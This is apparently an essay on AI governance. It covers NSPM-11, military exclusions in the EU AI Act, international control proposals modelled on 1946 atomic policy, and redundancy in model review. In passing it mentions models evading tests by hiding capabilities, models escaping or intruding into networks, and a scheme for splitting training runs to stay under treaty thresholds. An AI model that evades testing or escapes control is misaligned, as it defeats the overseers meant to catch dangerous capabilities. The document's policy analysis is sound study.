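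A promise to stay within the law may also do little to limit military use where few laws apply. No American statute bans autonomous weapons. The main restriction is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite this policy, so a supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" doesn't know which uses that will cover in a year.

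Limits on surveillance are harder to leave to a company. Congress and the courts should decide how much the state may learn about its citizens, and one firm can't settle that by refusing to help. A company's limit protects the public only while its competitors keep the same limit, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised these concerns.

A company should be able to refuse a use before the sale without being punished, because the armed forces can then plan without it. After the sale, it should have no power to interrupt lawful operations, because objecting during one may endanger people who had relied on the company. It should also have to disclose what it has trained the model to refuse, because an unexpected refusal in combat is the danger that worried the appeals court.

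### What NSPM-11 requires

On 5 June, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that do national security work, and it replaces one from the Biden administration.

Agencies must make the most advanced models broadly available to their national security staff "without delay" and buy them from several vendors. They should normally adapt commercial or open-source models. If those don't suit the agency's security or mission needs, it may commission customised models or develop its own.

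Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can stop them using a system their forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Claude Gov seems to have already met this rule for remote control. It is less clear whether a refusal that the company trained into the model before delivery would violate the rule.

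Systems must also be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions, and robustness means continuing to do so when conditions change. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, though the definition doesn't specify who must have that ability.

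| Task | Officials responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, then review it every year | Defense secretary | 3 September 2026 |
| Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | 3 September 2026 |
| Speed up the buying of models from several vendors | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence and heads of agencies with intelligence units | 3 October 2026 |
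| Propose standard methods for testing AI | Defense secretary, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | 3 October 2026 |
| End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | Defense secretary, Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads, each for their own systems | No date |
| Make sure that use respects privacy and civil liberties | Commanders, directors and agency heads | Continuing |

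An agency head can grant a waiver of up to a year to keep working with a company that has breached the policy, but must report the waiver to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), expects agencies to turn the memorandum's principles into contract terms. It also thinks the new directive on autonomous weapons could radically change American policy.

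All the officials who write, review and apply these rules belong to the executive branch. The memorandum doesn't require testing by anyone outside that branch, or a report to Congress when a system fails. Its published text defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term again. The president also ordered a classified annex, which may deal with incidents, but a developer without access wouldn't know whether it does.

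The rule on control has another gap. Suppose a company discovers that a model it sold to the Pentagon can be tricked into leaking secrets. Under the rule, the company must not be able to shut the model down without government approval, but the memorandum doesn't say who gives that approval or set a deadline for the decision.

### Where European civilian law stops

The European Union's AI Act, the broadest civilian AI law, divides supervision between the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and national authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can tell a developer to withdraw a model and fine the developer if it doesn't comply. National authorities supervise most of the systems that companies build with those models, such as software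 for hiring staff. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office can supervise the system too.

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The preamble explains that EU treaties leave national security to member states, and that international law is a better way to regulate lethal force.

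The word "exclusively" would be easy to apply to a missile guidance program, but not to a general model that an army shares with civilian customers.

| What happens | Who supervises under the AI Act | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells one model to hospitals and an army | The AI Office for the model; a national authority for a hospital's system | The army finds a dangerous fault and nobody tells the hospitals |
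| The company trains a special version for armies alone | The AI Office for the civilian version | Civilian tests don't cover the changes, and it is unclear how far the rules on models reach the military version |
| An army retrains the model after buying it | Nobody, while the use stays military | The developer's safety tests no longer describe the system |
| The police borrow the army's system | A national authority, and the police must make sure that the system complies | The army keeps its test records secret |

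Under the Commission's guidelines, a civilian firm that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute to modify it takes on the duties of a model developer. A firm that substantially changes a high-risk civilian system also becomes responsible for it. The Act places no such duty on an army that makes the same changes for its own use, though national defence rules may.

American policy has a similar boundary. The White House budget office sets rules for AI in civilian agencies, and under NSPM-11 the rules for national security systems should be consistent with the civilian rules only "to the extent appropriate".

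### Whether military and civilian AI can be separated

If armed forces had their own separate AI, civilian law could exclude military AI without leaving these gaps. Klyman and Piliero doubt that such a separation is possible, because the same abilities serve both civilian and military purposes. But Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models, because those models give attackers new ways into military systems and contain personal data that could help an enemy find targets.

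The computers are the easiest part to separate. Armed forces already run classified networks, and NSPM-11 calls for high-security computing centres and a test range for national security AI. Lin found that a developer can supply a model to such a network without being able to watch or change it.

Separating the staff is harder, because most people who can train frontier models work for companies. A developer can put employees with security clearances in a separate unit, but they will still learn from civilian colleagues and share their methods. The government is also moving away from separation. NSPM-11 directs officials to set up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems.

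Money is the biggest obstacle to building separate models. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, a small fraction of what Belfield expects the largest training runs to cost. A military would need a budget many times larger to pay for its own frontier model, or would have to accept a weaker model than the public can buy. The military model would also have fewer users, so some faults that millions of civilian customers would have found might first appear in combat.

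Even a ban on one developer's models can't easily keep the models' work out of military products. Some defence contractors had used Claude, to varying degrees, to create the products they sold. A contractor that stops using Claude may still deliver code that Claude wrote earlier.

Claude Gov is a compromise. It has the same developer as the commercial models but different safeguards and a different usage policy. This probably makes sense for most military work, including translation and logistics. A wholly separate model is easier to justify for a narrow task such as missile defence, where a smaller model might be enough and the military could afford to train and test it from scratch. For everything else, whoever writes the rules has to assume that a civilian model and its military version share faults.

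### Three duties that need an owner

The first duty is to test a model after modifying it. NSPM-11 calls for standard test methods but doesn't require a new test each time a unit retrains a model or connects it to a weapon. The unit that makes the change should pay for the test, and someone outside the unit should judge the result. The obvious candidate in the Pentagon is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created in 1983 to assess weapons independently of the services buying them. The director reports to Congress as well as the defence secretary. Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, so it would need more people before it could take on AI.

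The second is reporting incidents. Claude Gov records risk scores for the requests it receives, but Anthropic can't see them. Military users may therefore see failures that the developer would have to correct in the next model. One military office should have to send the technical facts to the developer and to CAISSI within a fixed time, after removing operational details. The NSA's AI Security Center could do this, since NSPM-11 already gives it a role in sharing threat intelligence with companies. But the NSA may want to keep a useful flaw secret, so any decision to delay a report should go to the congressional intelligence committees. Developers should likewise have to warn the military about faults that civilian customers find, because a copy of the model on a classified network keeps the fault until somebody replaces it.

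The third is the power to withdraw a model. The company shouldn't hold this power once forces depend on the model, and the commander using the model has strong reasons to keep it running. A senior Pentagon official outside the operational chain of command, such as the chief digital and AI officer, should be able to suspend a model across the department. If the developer or the test director sent a formal warning, that official would have to suspend the model or explain in writing, within days, why the forces should keep using it. The defence secretary could overrule a suspension in an emergency, but would have to sign the decision and tell the armed services committees in Congress.

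## Reserving the most dangerous work for an international body

A defence secretary can suspend a model across the American armed forces, but has no authority over a laboratory in another country that is training a more dangerous one. A government that restricts its own developers may also fall behind one that doesn't. Some people would therefore reserve the most dangerous activities for an international body and leave the rest to individual countries. The United States proposed this for atomic energy in 1946, and several groups have since proposed it for AI.

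### The dangerous activities of 1946

Early in 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the second most senior official in the State Department, worked on a policy for the international control of atomic energy. It relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, later chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Its most influential member was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, came out in March.

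The consultants wanted an Atomic Development Authority to take over every activity that led directly to a bomb:

- mining and owning uranium and thorium;
- building and running the plants that turn them into bomb material;
- research on atomic explosives.

Countries would keep all other research, and could build and run the kinds of power reactors the consultants considered safe. The Authority would license this work, help with designs and send inspectors, who would mainly look for secret mining.

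The consultants preferred ownership because they didn't think inspection alone could work. If countries ran their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each plant was making reactor fuel or preparing for a bomb, and the early steps are the same. Governments would also keep competing and suspecting one another. But if only the Authority could lawfully own uranium, a country found mining it would be in violation whatever its purpose. The consultants also expected an agency with its own laboratories to attract better scientists than one that only policed other people's work, and its staff to be more likely to recognise a new route to a bomb.

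The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others, which could respond using the plants on their own territory.

### What Baruch changed

The financier Bernard Baruch, chosen by President Truman, presented the plan to a new United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch loosened the rule on ownership, offering "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. His main addition was swift penalties for countries that broke the rules, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not use their vetoes to block. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, once the controls were working.

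Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, then discuss controls, and the veto would stay. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign surveyors and abandon its own bomb programme while the United States still had the only bombs, two of which it tested in the Pacific that July.

The UN commission endorsed the main points of the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never settled the dispute. The negotiators reported a stalemate in 1948 and suspended their talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) faults the Americans for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required.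 A better offer might also have failed, because Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945. Still, anyone who proposes a similar bargain for AI should specify what the leading country gives up at each stage, and what its rivals get before they open their facilities to inspection.

### A consortium, an agency and a halt

Most proposals for AI set the boundary with a computing threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetic operations, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. Belfield puts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 trillion trillion operations. Before training a model, a developer knows roughly how much computing it plans to use, but nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

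Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a plan similar to the 1946 one. A single international consortium would have a monopoly on advanced AI, and its member states would forbid anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Cloud companies, which already track the size of their customers' jobs, would block anything larger. National governments would supervise runs above a lower threshold, and narrow systems for tasks such as medical imaging or fraud detection would continue as before.

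The consortium would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to make provably safe versions. It would build stronger models only if it succeeded. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives. Hausenloy and colleagues leave open how to persuade governments to adopt the ban.

Other proposals set different thresholds. The review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes one in which a joint laboratory would take over at 10²³ FLOP, and another in which a joint laboratory would take over once the risk was no longer tolerable, regardless of the amount of computing.

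Belfield's plan has four institutions and leaves much more to companies. National regulators would supervise training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP. An International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of the most advanced chips to any country whose rules the agency hadn't certified. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would carry out the largest training runs through a partnership, which would eventually absorb the remaining projects.

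He compares the partnership to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and the largest contributors get more of the technology. He ranks the partnership above private companies and a US national project on safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but below both on feasibility. China would be outside the partnership and probably outside the agency.

Barnett and Scher, who argued against a US national project, have since helped to draft the halt they prefer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let nobody build AI far more capable than people, not even an international laboratory. Their draft treaty has these limits:

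- It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and post-training runs above 10²³.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and can use only methods on an approved list.
- Smaller runs need no permission.
- Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a declared and monitored building.

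The treaty would also restrict research that makes general AI more capable or cheaper to train. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work and could exempt safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

| Plan | What the international body takes over | What states and firms keep | How the line is drawn | Who enforces it |
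|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Development Authority, 1946 | Uranium, bomb-material plants and explosives research | Other research and safe reactors | By type of activity | The Authority; under Baruch's version, also UN members without a veto |
| Multinational consortium, 2023 | All training of advanced AI | Narrow AI and smaller models | 10²⁴ FLOP, falling over time | Member states, through cloud companies and export controls |
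| Belfield's four institutions | Standards and monitoring; later, an allied partnership takes over the largest runs | Training under national rules, until the partnership absorbs it | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | National regulators, with chip-exporting states behind them |
| Proposed halt, 2025 | Approval of medium-sized runs; nobody may do larger ones | Small runs, existing models and narrow AI | 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, plus limits on chips and research | American and Chinese inspectors, the Technical Body and, as a last resort, any member state |

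Companies would still own their data centres under the proposed halt, so the halt depends on the kind of inspection that the 1946 consultants distrusted. But Scher and colleagues follow the consultants in making the activity itself illegal. If a developer trains a model beyond the limits without permission, the treaty presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence, whatever the real purpose.

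### A model that starts below the line

Suppose the halt is in force and an American company wants to train a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the training run would take about nine days on 1,000 H100s. The Technical Body would see the code and data beforehand. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission, and the Technical Body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

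The company then improves the model through reinforcement learning. A single run of 5 × 10²² FLOP would again need approval, but ten rounds of 9 × 10²¹ FLOP would each fall below the monitoring threshold. The company could do all ten in about 66 days on 16 H100s in an ordinary office. They would total 9 × 10²² FLOP, nine times the threshold, but the draft's limits apply to each run, and it has no explicit rule for adding runs together.

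Nobody outside the company would routinely notice the work, though an employee might report it or an intelligence agency might detect it. The Executive Council could then order a challenge inspection, but only if the United States and China both agreed, so the American government could protect an American company. The host country would also have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. Officials could search vehicles leaving the site for chips during that time, but the company could delete its records or send the weights elsewhere within minutes.

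Under the consortium plan, the original run would be legal too. A cloud company might notice later jobs, but it would see their size and not what the model had learned. The consortium could then lower the threshold for everyone's future runs, but the developer would keep the model it already had. Under Belfield's plan, the run would be more than 100 times too small to require the developer to notify anyone. But he would have regulators test models of any size before release, so a national regulator might discover the new abilities and refuse to allow the release. His international agency would learn of them only from that regulator, and nobody outside the developer would see a model that it kept for internal use.

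A treaty could close part of this gap by counting all the training a model has ever received and requiring new tests after each large increase. Those rules wouldn't help if the developer found a better training method. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve as much in three years as 2.7 × 10²⁵ does today, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. To compensate, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to shrink from 16 H100s to fewer than two within two years.

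Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing required by a factor of about seven. This is why the draft restricts research. Each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and penalises forbidden work. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 staff, few enough to make this conceivable. But a few people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary computers would be very hard to find.

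If the Technical Body's tests showed that small models were becoming too capable, its director-general could lower the thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Models that exist before a treaty begins are harder to deal with. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models and limits only the amount of further training. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments have to control its use as well. In August 2025 Scher's team thought existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. Since then models have broken into other companies' computers and taken on more of the work of building their successors. A treaty signed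 now would probably have to include, from the start, supervision of how people use existing models.

### Chips in place of uranium

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" object that AI has no scarce material like uranium to guard, since a trained model is only a file. AI also has no obvious equivalent of the 1946 list, because the same abilities serve both civilian and dangerous purposes.

The 1946 list was less clear than it looks, however. The consultants counted some reactors as safe partly because they expected to "denature" the fuel by mixing in other forms of the same element that would make it hard to use in a bomb. People questioned this within weeks. In April the Department of State announced that a group of Manhattan Project scientists had met to assess denaturing, and they concluded that it would help but could not make a system of control safe by itself. In 1962 the United States successfully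 tested a bomb made from plutonium that it classed as reactor-grade. Negotiators can still use an imperfect list if somebody has the authority to revise it.

Belfield argues that advanced chips can make up for the lack of a scarce material to monitor, because they are scarcer than much of what nuclear inspectors watch. Each of the sensitive nuclear-related goods that suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have one to three. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all the leading AI chips. Belfield and his colleagues estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of all high-end chips, so rules on them needn't affect phones or laptops. Governments could give each chip an identity number and record every sale.

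Chips also become outdated within a few years, so a country cut off from new ones falls behind. Uranium keeps indefinitely.

A register of new chips would miss the ones people already own. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be very difficult to find. Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. Training needs much faster connections between chips, so slower cables could prevent it, at least with the methods of 2025. Security features built into the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable versions to take another two to five years. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site or switching the chips off.

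Scarcity can also be temporary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, believed that the Soviet Union would struggle to find enough uranium, but it got what it needed from its own mines and from others in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. China is already developing its own supply of AI chips. Controlling chips can probably delay a determined country and make a large secret project easier to detect, but it can't take back a model that someone has already trained.

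### How far to copy nuclear non-proliferation

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, offers countries help with peaceful nuclear power if they give up the bomb and accept inspections. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft of a ban on dangerous AI development, borrows principles from it and from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Belfield's chips agreement offers a bargain similar to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's, with chips as the reward. He acknowledges that it would encourage smuggling, antagonise China and seem unfair to countries that had to ask permission. But he argues that America's export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least let an excluded country get chips by adopting safe practices.

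The nuclear treaty has 191 members and has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and tested a bomb. Belfield still considers the nuclear system a remarkable success. Scher and colleagues don't think that record is good enough, because they believe a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone.

The proposed treaty would therefore require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it or bomb the data centre, and the Executive Council would review the attack. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. An attack on a data centre in China or America,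 which do have them, could start the catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous gradually has good reason to prefer Belfield's weaker system, which can survive a few violations.

### Who checks the international body, and who uses its models

Baruch tried to abolish the veto, but Scher and colleagues give one to each of the two countries most likely to break the rules, because neither would join otherwise. Both countries also get everything the Technical Body knows and run their own intelligence operations to check it. These arrangements make it hard for either to cheat the other, but they do little to protect anyone else, because the two can amend the treaty without any other member's consent and so could agree to relax the limits. Other countries would need seats on the council, or at least a right to see the evidence behind its decisions.

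Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor private computers. They answer that without a halt, perhaps ten people or fewer could end up controlling a superintelligence.

Belfield's agency would have a different conflict of interest because, like the IAEA, it would both promote the technology and check its safety. Those two jobs can conflict badly, as was already clear from the US Atomic Energy Commission by 1974. If one office certified countries and another spread the benefits, the certifiers would have less reason to overlook a failure.

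A consortium with a monopoly would need the most supervision. *Taking control* (2023) would have it set the threshold above which nobody else may develop AI, so it would decide how far its own monopoly extends. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency to ensure the consortium follows the best safety practices, but the agency has no clear power to stop it. Outside scientists couldn't easily supervise it instead, because the consortium would vet its research before sharing it even with researchers from member states. A separate body should set the threshold and hold the power to halt the consortium's training, and member states should choose its staff independently of the consortium's managers.

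Hausenloy and colleagues say more about sharing the benefits than about who could give instructions to the consortium's models. They expect the first results to be scientific discoveries, which the consortium could give to every member at almost no cost. Later, its members might deploy general-purpose systems and share the profits. But a model that can do most economic work could probably also plan a military campaign or run a surveillance system, and each member would want to know whether the others could use it that way.

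The consultants of 1946 relied on geography to keep any one country from seizing the Authority's assets. Spreading copies of a model among several countries would make the model easier to steal, while keeping it in one place would give the host government a chance to take it. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral host such as Singapore, though a small state might struggle to resist pressure from a large one.

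Belfield describes chips that would start a training run only after several parties had approved it cryptographically. A consortium could apply the same rule to running a finished model, so that neither its staff nor the host government could use the model alone. Members would have to agree beforehand which uses require everyone's approval and whether a country facing an attack could ask for an exception.

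## Checking a division of authority for gaps

If every member of an international consortium must approve a risky use, each member has a veto. Plans for dividing authority within one country also tend to add approvals, such as an auditor's alongside a company safety team's, or an outside assessor's alongside the NSA's. Arithmetic shows how much an extra approval can reduce the danger, and when it makes matters worse. Following one hypothetical model through the whole plan then shows where nobody has authority to act.

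### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in government, which reformers usually treat as waste, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The paper opens with an emergency landing. Something had gone wrong with the rudder of Landau's airliner, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they have so many backups.

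Landau relied on a result by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough duplicate parts. In the passages quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), Landau argues that this is affordable because the chance of failure falls much faster than the cost rises. Jonathan Bendor, quoted on the website Farnam Street, later gave the example of a car with two separate brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in 10 and neither affects the other, both fail together one time in 100. With a third such circuit, all three would fail together one time in 1,000.

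Landau's other argument applies more directly to AI testing. An organisation with no duplication can't detect its own errors, according to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). If only one agency tests a model and wrongly finds it safe, the mistake looks exactly like a correct result. A conflicting result from another team's separate test would show that the model needs to be checked again.

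Duplicates help much less if one event can disable them all. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems, which engineers had thought practically impossible. The crash killed 112 people.

Overlapping government programmes are seldom designed to be independent of each other. Doran argues in *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) that Congress creates them mostly by accident, because several committees each want a share of the subject. Someone dividing authority over AI therefore can't assume that two agencies with overlapping authority will make different mistakes.

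### What a second approval adds

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous models and misses 20%. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody knows how many a real reviewer would catch. Now add a second reviewer who is equally accurate and whose mistakes are independent of the first's. If either reviewer can stop a release, a dangerous model gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both must object to stop a release, they stop only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of dangerous models, and 36% get through. Adding the second reviewer therefore cuts the share that gets through to a fifth if either can stop a release, but nearly doubles it if both must object.

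If 10% of dangerous models are invisible to both reviewers, but each still catches 80% overall, then each must catch eight-ninths of the visible ones. Together they miss 1 in 81 of those, or about 1% of all dangerous models. With the invisible 10%, the total missed is about 11%, almost three times the 4% that independent reviewers would miss. A third reviewer with the same blind spot would barely help, and no number of such reviewers could bring the total below 10%.

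| Rule | Dangerous models missed if mistakes are independent | Dangerous models missed if 10% are invisible to everyone | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, and either can stop a release | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| Two reviewers, and both must object | 36% | 29% | 1% |

The last column assumes that each reviewer wrongly stops 10% of safe models, again independently. Whether the extra false alarms are worthwhile depends on how common dangerous models are. If one model in 10 is dangerous, adding a second reviewer who can stop a release alone blocks about five more safe models for every extra dangerous one caught. If one in 100 is dangerous, it blocks more than 50. A company would find that hard to accept for an ordinary upgrade, but a government might accept it for models that could help someone start a pandemic.

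Reducing the blind spots that reviewers share may help more than adding reviewers. Jones (2025), in a NASA presentation on backup systems, recommends using different technologies and manufacturers, keeping the parts separate, and avoiding shared control or power. For AI, this would mean reviewers with their own tests, staff and budgets. If two reviewers both use the developer's test results, their decisions depend on the same evidence. Even reviewers with different tests could both fail if the model recognises that it is being tested and hides what it can do.

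### How an extra check can backfire

After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure in three ways, which he called common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

Common-mode error means that duplicate safeguards fail together, or that an added one creates a new danger. More guards mean more people who might help a thief or attack the person they protect, as two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards did when they killed her in 1984. An extra AI tester may need a copy of the weights. If each organisation with a copy has a 2% chance of losing it each year, the chance that at least one of five loses it is almost 10%. Tests can also cause accidents, as Britain's AI Security Institute discovered in July.

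Social shirking happens when people put in less effort because they expect someone else to catch the problem. In the example above, two independent reviewers who each relaxed until they caught only 55% of dangerous models would together do no better than one careful reviewer who caught 80%. The skipped checks at Minot show how easily this can happen.

Overcompensation means taking bigger risks because the system seems safer. The joint that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had two rubber seals. Engineers had found damage to the first seal on earlier flights, but NASA kept flying, partly because the second seal was a backup. Both seals stiffened in the cold on the morning of the launch. An AI company could similarly train riskier models because it expects reviewers to stop the worst ones. If two reviewers share a blind spot and together miss 11% of dangerous models, the benefit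 of the second reviewer disappears once the company increases the number of dangerous models it submits by 80%.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system with increasing numbers of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including common-mode error. This is modest evidence, since a simulation depends on assumptions about how guards behave. Still, anyone who proposes another AI reviewer should have to explain what it will detect that the existing ones can't, and how adding it will change everyone else's behaviour.

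### When agencies share a field

Few American agencies have a subject to themselves. The average American law gives powers to almost three agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, distinguish four ways in which Congress does this:

- Several agencies do the same job, as when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law.
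- Each agency regulates a different part of one field, as in food safety, where 15 agencies have a role.
- Agencies with different missions have to cooperate, as park managers and border police do on federal land.
- Every agency must agree before something can happen, so each has a veto.

Freeman and Rossi regard vetoes as the hardest arrangement to coordinate, because one agency can block a useful project such as a power line. But a review of dangerous models is meant to let a single agency block one. That benefit is lost if all the agencies must agree before they restrict a model, because a developer then needs to persuade only one of them. This is the both-must-object rule, which has a 36% miss rate.

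An agency can also have a say without having a veto. In Freeman and Rossi's examples, some laws allow the lead agency to consult another agency, and others require it to. A stronger rule requires the lead agency to publish the advice and its reply. Under the still stronger rule for hydroelectric dams, the energy regulator must follow other agencies' recommendations unless it publishes findings that the recommendations conflict with its legal duties. Under Executive Order 14409, the Commerce Department has only the right to be consulted.

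The 4% figure assumes that the second reviewer can stop a release. If it can only advise, and the lead agency accepts half of the objections it would not have raised itself, 12% of dangerous models get through. Freeman and Rossi note that advice can work almost like a veto when an agency that ignores it is likely to lose in court. An agency seldom faces that risk when it ignores secret advice about a classified test.

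Coordination can save time, but it can also make reviewers' mistakes more alike. In 2006, nine federal agencies agreed to coordinate permits for power lines. Companies still had to go from one agency to the next, so in 2009 the agencies agreed on a lead agency for each project, deadlines and a shared record. A shared record would be riskier for AI reviewers, because an error in it would mislead all of them. The environmental and car safety regulators found a better compromise when they wrote joint rules for vehicles. They pooled their data and criticised each other's methods, but each kept its own model for estimating costs and benefits.

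When two independent reviewers disagree, someone has to settle it. Engineers have a similar problem with backup parts. McCormack's *Rechtin on Ultraquality* quotes an engineering textbook on a launch vehicle with two sets of controls. The system that chose between them was far more complex and expensive than its designers expected, though it did save a valuable mission. In AI reviews, the person who settles disputes can become a new single point of failure, particularly if that person also wants the model released.

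Merging the agencies doesn't remove the problem. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, argues that governments always have to choose between lumping decisions together and splitting them up. When Congress combined parts of more than 40 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, many of the old disputes continued inside the new department. Division has a further advantage if the agencies' aims differ from the legislature's. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) modelled agencies that choose their own policies and effort, and found that duplication can then help legislators get what they want. A second AI reviewer is therefore most useful if its reasons for preferring a particular answer differ from the first reviewer's.

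### Harm that comes before the review

A review at release can't prevent harm that has already happened. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that 40% of the expected harm from a model arises before its release, through theft, escape or misuse inside the company. Even a perfect review then prevents at most 60% of the total. One reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining harm prevents 48% of the total, and two such reviewers, working independently and each able to stop the release, prevent about 58%.

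An earlier check can be much cruder and still add more. A checkpoint that prevents only half of the harm before release would prevent another 20 percentage points of the total. Together with an ordinary reviewer at release, it would prevent 68% of all harm, more than a perfect review at release alone. The real share of harm that occurs before release is unknown, but the incidents of July 2026 make it hard to argue that it is close to zero.

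### One model under four divisions

A designer can find gaps that the arithmetic can't show by taking a hypothetical model through the plan one event at a time. For each event, the designer asks who decides, what evidence that person has, how soon an answer must come, and what happens if no answer comes.

Suppose a model is very good at breaking into computers and can guide an amateur through the difficult steps of making a pathogen. During training, it gets into a university's network. Its developers then use it to write code for its successor, and later want to release the model. An air force asks for a copy to plan operations. Three months after the release, a user finds a way around the safeguards on biology.

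The table applies this story to four simplified designs. The two that involve the NSA resemble Executive Order 14409 and the American AI Security Act. The military design draws on nuclear custody, and the international one draws on the proposal for a multinational consortium. Each cell shows who can decide, or that nobody can.

| | Company builds; NSA tests if invited | Commerce writes the rules; NSA reviews by a deadline | Civilian project trains; military takes custody | International body trains above a threshold |
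|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The company | The company | The project's civilian board | The international body above the threshold; each country below it |
| Internal use | The company | The company | The board, for the project's copy | The international body |
| Custody of weights | The company | The company | The military, though the project also keeps a copy | The international body, on the host country's territory |
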